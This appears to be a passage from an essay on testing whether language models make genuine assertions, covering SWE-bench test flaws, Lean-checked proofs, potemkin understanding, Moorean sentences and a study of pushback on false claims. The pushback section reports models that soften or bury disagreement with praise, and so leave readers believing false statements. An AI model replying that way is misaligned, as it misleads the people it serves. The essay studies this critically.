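Running a program seems a safer check, as long as the tests are right. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a human-validated set of 500 real software problems, to evaluate models more reliably. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

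These faults affect both pass rates in the odds calculation. Suppose a test calls a function by a name that the problem description never mentions. A good programmer who picks a different name will fail, while a model that remembers the original solution may pass. At least 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty tests, so a very high score could partly reflect memory. (The audited problems weren't a random sample, so we can't assume that 59.4 per cent of the rest are faulty too.)

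Mathematics has a stricter kind of check. People can write statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer can check every step. Without such a check, a proof can look complete and still be wrong. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI's own attempts with an internal model were probably correct on at least five of the ten problems, but experts rejected one proof that the company had been confident about.

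OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced by another unreleased model. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

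The published results are also a selection. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong, which they need to know to judge an unchecked proof.

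How well a manuscript is written doesn't establish whether its proof is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. When she asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction identifies a wrong step, so neither shows that a proof is invalid.

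A conclusion can also be true even though the proof given for it fails. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after they were corrected.

### Whether the checked statement is the right one

Even a perfect check in Lean covers only the statement written in Lean. If a formaliser adds an assumption that no number could satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of almost any conclusion about every number that satisfies it, because there are no such numbers to provide a counterexample. The proof is correct, but it doesn't prove the theorem in the paper.

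*Studying proof data with proof theory* mentions a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The preprint argues that the content of parts of the proof doesn't match their Lean versions. It treats this as a separate issue from whether the informal proof is correct, which it could still be.

Mismatches are fairly common even when experts write the statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised 50 theorems by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI systems look for mistakes. The AI systems found errors in 11 of the formalisations. They also found that seven of the original papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorems were false as stated. The AI reviewers were useful because the researchers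 could check each reported mistake against the paper, which they did before making corrections.

The word "formalised" can make a proof look correct without showing that it is. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives such a label to the main results of 19 of the 38 families it lists from OpenAI's release, but warns that the label doesn't imply that anyone compiled the files or checked everything the proofs depend on. We also need to know that someone ran the check, and that someone who understands the theorem compared it with the Lean statement.

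Checks of this kind detect incorrect answers, and Lean also rejects strings it can't interpret, but they can't show whether anyone is asserting the answer. This hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### Changing the wording or the meaning

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, but we can vary the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. "What is the capital of Turkey?" and "Which Turkish city is the seat of government?" should get the same answer, although they share few words. "What is the largest city in Turkey?" looks more like the original question, but the answer is different. The teacher with the largest-city rule would say "Istanbul" each time, which is right only for the question about size.

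A test needs both rewordings that keep the meaning and rewordings that change it. A system that gave the same answer to everything would pass a test made only of the first kind, and one that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would pass a test made only of the second. Giving credit only when a system gets both questions in a pair right also helps, because guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs.

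Kaixuan Huang and colleagues used a mathematical version of this test in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The simple alteration left the original method of solution usable, while the hard one made a small change that made the method fail. Suppose a problem asks how many ways five people can sit in a row, which has the answer 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A simple alteration would ask about six people, and the same method gives the right answer, 720. A hard alteration would seat the six at a round table and count only their order around it. The method still gives 720, but the right answer is 120.

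On the hard versions, o1-mini's score fell by about 16 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13. Both were strong models when the study began. The researchers suspected that models sometimes apply a learned method without checking whether it fits. That plausibly explains some errors, but part of the drop may have come from the new problems being harder. A comparison with unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty would help separate these explanations. Both models are now old, so the result is better evidence for the testing method than for what current models can do.

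Translation changes nearly all the wording at once. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then used a panel of language models to compare the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated strongly with the amount of text in each language on the web (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). The judges only have to compare two English texts, but a good round trip doesn't guarantee a good translation into the other language. For example, a system that returned the English sentence unchanged both times would preserve it perfectly.

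These tests show different things about content under different theories of meaning. If a word's meaning comes from its role in inference, as Piantadosi and Hill think, a model that stops making an inference when the wording changes has a weaker grasp of the meaning. But if meaning comes from a name's history, the failure shows only ignorance. Luke, the student who wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof, would do badly on any test about Peano, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

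### Explaining a concept and using it

A person who can explain a concept can usually apply it, so examiners often ask only for a definition and a few examples. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that this practice relies on a fact about people that may not hold for machines. The title refers to the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

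Let *X* be all the questions one could ask about a concept, let f*(x) be the correct answer to question *x*, and let *F* be the set of ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A small set of questions *S* is a good test for people if

for every f in F: if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f(x) = f*(x) for all x in X

For example, if everyone who misunderstands "capital" thinks it means "largest city", asking for the capital of Turkey is enough to test whether a person understands the word. But a model may misunderstand it in a way that no person does. Its answers would then follow a pattern outside *F*, and passing the questions in *S* would not guarantee that its other answers are correct. Mancoridis and colleagues call this situation *potemkin understanding*.

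In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. It's hard to imagine a person doing all three unless they were being careless.

The main experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but they often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time when recognising examples, which gave an error score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means doing no better than chance. They failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples.

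These results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept. They are less convincing as evidence that models misunderstand concepts in a way people never do, because the study didn't give people the same tasks. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, which is why Turing's examiner asked follow-up questions. Some tasks also require more than understanding the concept. For example, a model that has never heard English may know what a rhyme is and still sometimes misjudge which words rhyme.

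Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately which it was. GPT-4o often disagreed with its earlier output, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely did. This test doesn't need an answer key, but it can't detect a consistent mistake, because a system that always confused capitals with largest cities, for example, would still agree with itself.

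More recent results suggest that producing correct language and judging it can still come apart. In the other main part of their study, Burkert and colleagues gave models sentences written by professional linguists, who chose points of grammar that don't exist in English. A model had to say whether each sentence was grammatical. Many models that translated well did little better than chance. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

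MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here *TP* is the number of ungrammatical sentences the model flagged, *FN* the number it missed, *FP* the number of good sentences it wrongly flagged, and *TN* the number of good sentences it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The best model scored 0.36. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad sentences, a model that caught 40 per cent of the bad sentences and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the good ones would score about the same.

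The linguists kept the sentences that were hardest for current models, so low scores were partly built into the test, and we can't use them to estimate how often a model would miss an error in an ordinary letter. But the scores complicate the idea that language models have mastered form and lack only meaning. Whether a Finnish suffix follows the rules of Finnish is a matter of form, and a model that writes Finnish well may still miss a suffix that breaks them.

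### Sentences that nobody can sensibly assert

The tests so far concern correctness and content, but a competent speaker also knows what asserting something involves. A *Moorean sentence*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, can test this knowledge. An example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it." The sentence can be true, because it often rains without my knowing. Other people can truly say it about me, and I can say it about myself in the past tense, but it would be absurd for me to assert it now. According to Moore, asserting that it is raining implies that I believe it, which I then deny.

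Saying "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is absurd or sensible depending on its force, that is, on whether the speaker asserts both halves. A pupil who reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second as her own comment asserts only the second, so what she says is sensible. A system that judged the sentence by its wording alone would give the same verdict in both situations.

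*Assertion and Belief* uses this contrast to test 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers turned 200 simple claims into Moorean sentences, sensible sentences ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"), then asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences or inserting material between their halves generally didn't make them more acceptable.

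The researchers then changed the situation from asserting to reading aloud. The table shows by how many percentage points this changed the share of answers saying that the sentence made sense.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Sensible sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, with the first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

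In the last row, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." Nothing on her worksheet was about turns, so she wasn't reading the first half. Most of the models distinguished what Robin had read from what she had asserted. The classroom story therefore didn't just make them more tolerant of odd sentences, and this was clearest when they reasoned before answering.

This is good evidence that the models' judgements respond to force. It doesn't show that they work out what Robin could sensibly say from what she knows and believes, since they may have learned about the paradox from the many philosophical discussions of it. To investigate this, the researchers compared each model's predictions about what Robin would say with its interpretations of what she had said. If a listener interprets an utterance *u* by thinking about the speaker, then

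L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

*S(u | s)* is the probability that Robin would say *u* in situation *s*, *P(s)* is the probability of *s* before Robin speaks, and *L(s | u)* is the probability the listener should give *s* after hearing *u*. A listener who hears *u* should rule out any situation in which Robin would never say it, however common that situation is.

The models' explanations often didn't match their own predictions. In one of the 12 situations, Robin has checked and has good evidence for a claim, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. For example, she might have seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and still expect the floor to give way. Most of the models predicted that she would say the skywalk wasn't safe, rather than use the Moorean sentence. Yet when the same models were given the Moorean sentence, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. With reasoning,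 each family of models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations that its own predictions should have ruled out. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 per cent.

The models' written reasoning suggests how they reached their verdicts. When the Moorean sentence had no context, the models rejected it in about 70 per cent of the reasoning traces after naming the paradox or stating a rule that asserting something implies believing it. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models mostly reinterpreted it, for example by taking the first half as a report of what was written. No model worked out in its trace what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

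A student might also apply a rule about Moorean sentences correctly without being able to derive it, and the study doesn't show whether people's predictions and interpretations match any better than the models' do. The more important limitation is that the models were judging Robin's speech. A chess commentator can know which moves are legal without playing the game. Similarly, passing this test is evidence that a model can recognise assertions, but it doesn't show that the model makes them.

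### Letting a false claim pass

A test of how a chatbot behaves as a speaker should look at what it does in its own conversations. We expect people who give advice not to ignore an obvious mistake in the question. If a student asks a teacher for reading on why sunspots increase every hundred years, a good teacher will mention that the cycle lasts about eleven years.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests seven models this way in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asking for search terms for an exam or a professor asking for academic papers took the statement for granted. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked phrases in the replies that disputed or endorsed the statement. Its labels agreed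 fairly well with those of native speakers.

The models disputed false statements less often when users asked for information than when they asked for a verdict, although the size of the difference varied a lot. Some of the errors therefore weren't due to ignorance, since a model could identify the statement as false when asked. The models also disputed statements attributed to a textbook less often than those attributed to a friend. Deferring to a textbook is often sensible, but a model has less reason to do so when it can tell that the statement is false.

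Across all requests for information, 65.3 per cent of replies contained some disagreement. But 29.4 per cent mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60.1 per cent. A model might say that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" instead of saying that it was false. Replies averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three disputed the statement.

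To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading a reply. For English and German speakers, only explicit disagreement reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers judged the statement inaccurate in just 46.7 per cent of their final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8 per cent. With indirect disagreement, the figures were 28.7 and 28.6 per cent. For Chinese speakers, only the reply that praised the statement before indirectly disputing it reliably changed the ratings in the right direction.

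The participants were paid crowd workers, and students preparing for an exam might read more or less carefully. Still, the results show why it isn't enough to check that a reply contains the correct information. Even if everything in the reply is true, the reader could come away believing the false statement.

Prompting can easily change this behaviour. When the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute", models disputed false statements more often, but they sometimes disputed true ones too. The test must include true statements because a system that objected to everything would get a perfect score on false ones alone.

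The test bears on assertion because an asserter has to stand by what it says. If a model prints that a claim is false when asked about it, but praises the same claim as insightful when someone builds on it, it's hard to say what the model is committed to. But people are often inconsistent in this way out of politeness, and we don't conclude that they never assert anything. Silence isn't always a fault either, since a librarian who finds books on a subject for a reader hasn't endorsed the reader's beliefs about it. Failing the test is therefore better evidence that a chatbot's assertions are unreliable than that it makes none.

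### What behaviour can't settle

If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible behaviour, the ratio of pass rates in the odds calculation is always 1, so no number of behavioural tests will change the odds. This is not a problem on the generous view of imitation, where the only difficulty is that we can try just a small sample of conversations. Someone persuaded by Block's lookup table will also want to know how the system produces its replies, and probes and interventions on inner states can help answer that.

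Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept every result above and say that readers supply the meaning. An interpretationist could treat the same results as evidence of communicative intentions. The results can't show which position is right, because the dispute is about what the results are evidence of.

Behavioural tests also can't reveal the history that matters to Coelho Mollo and Millière, so they couldn't distinguish a trained chatbot from an accidental copy of one. That would require records of how the system came about. This is less of a problem for ordinary chatbots, because their developers know the chatbots were trained, even if they don't publish the details.

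It is harder to find out whether a system has interests, which Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter needs. A developer could train a chatbot to write that losing a user's trust is painful, or to write that it doesn't mind. Neither sentence would be evidence of whether anything is bad for the system, because the training would explain either one.
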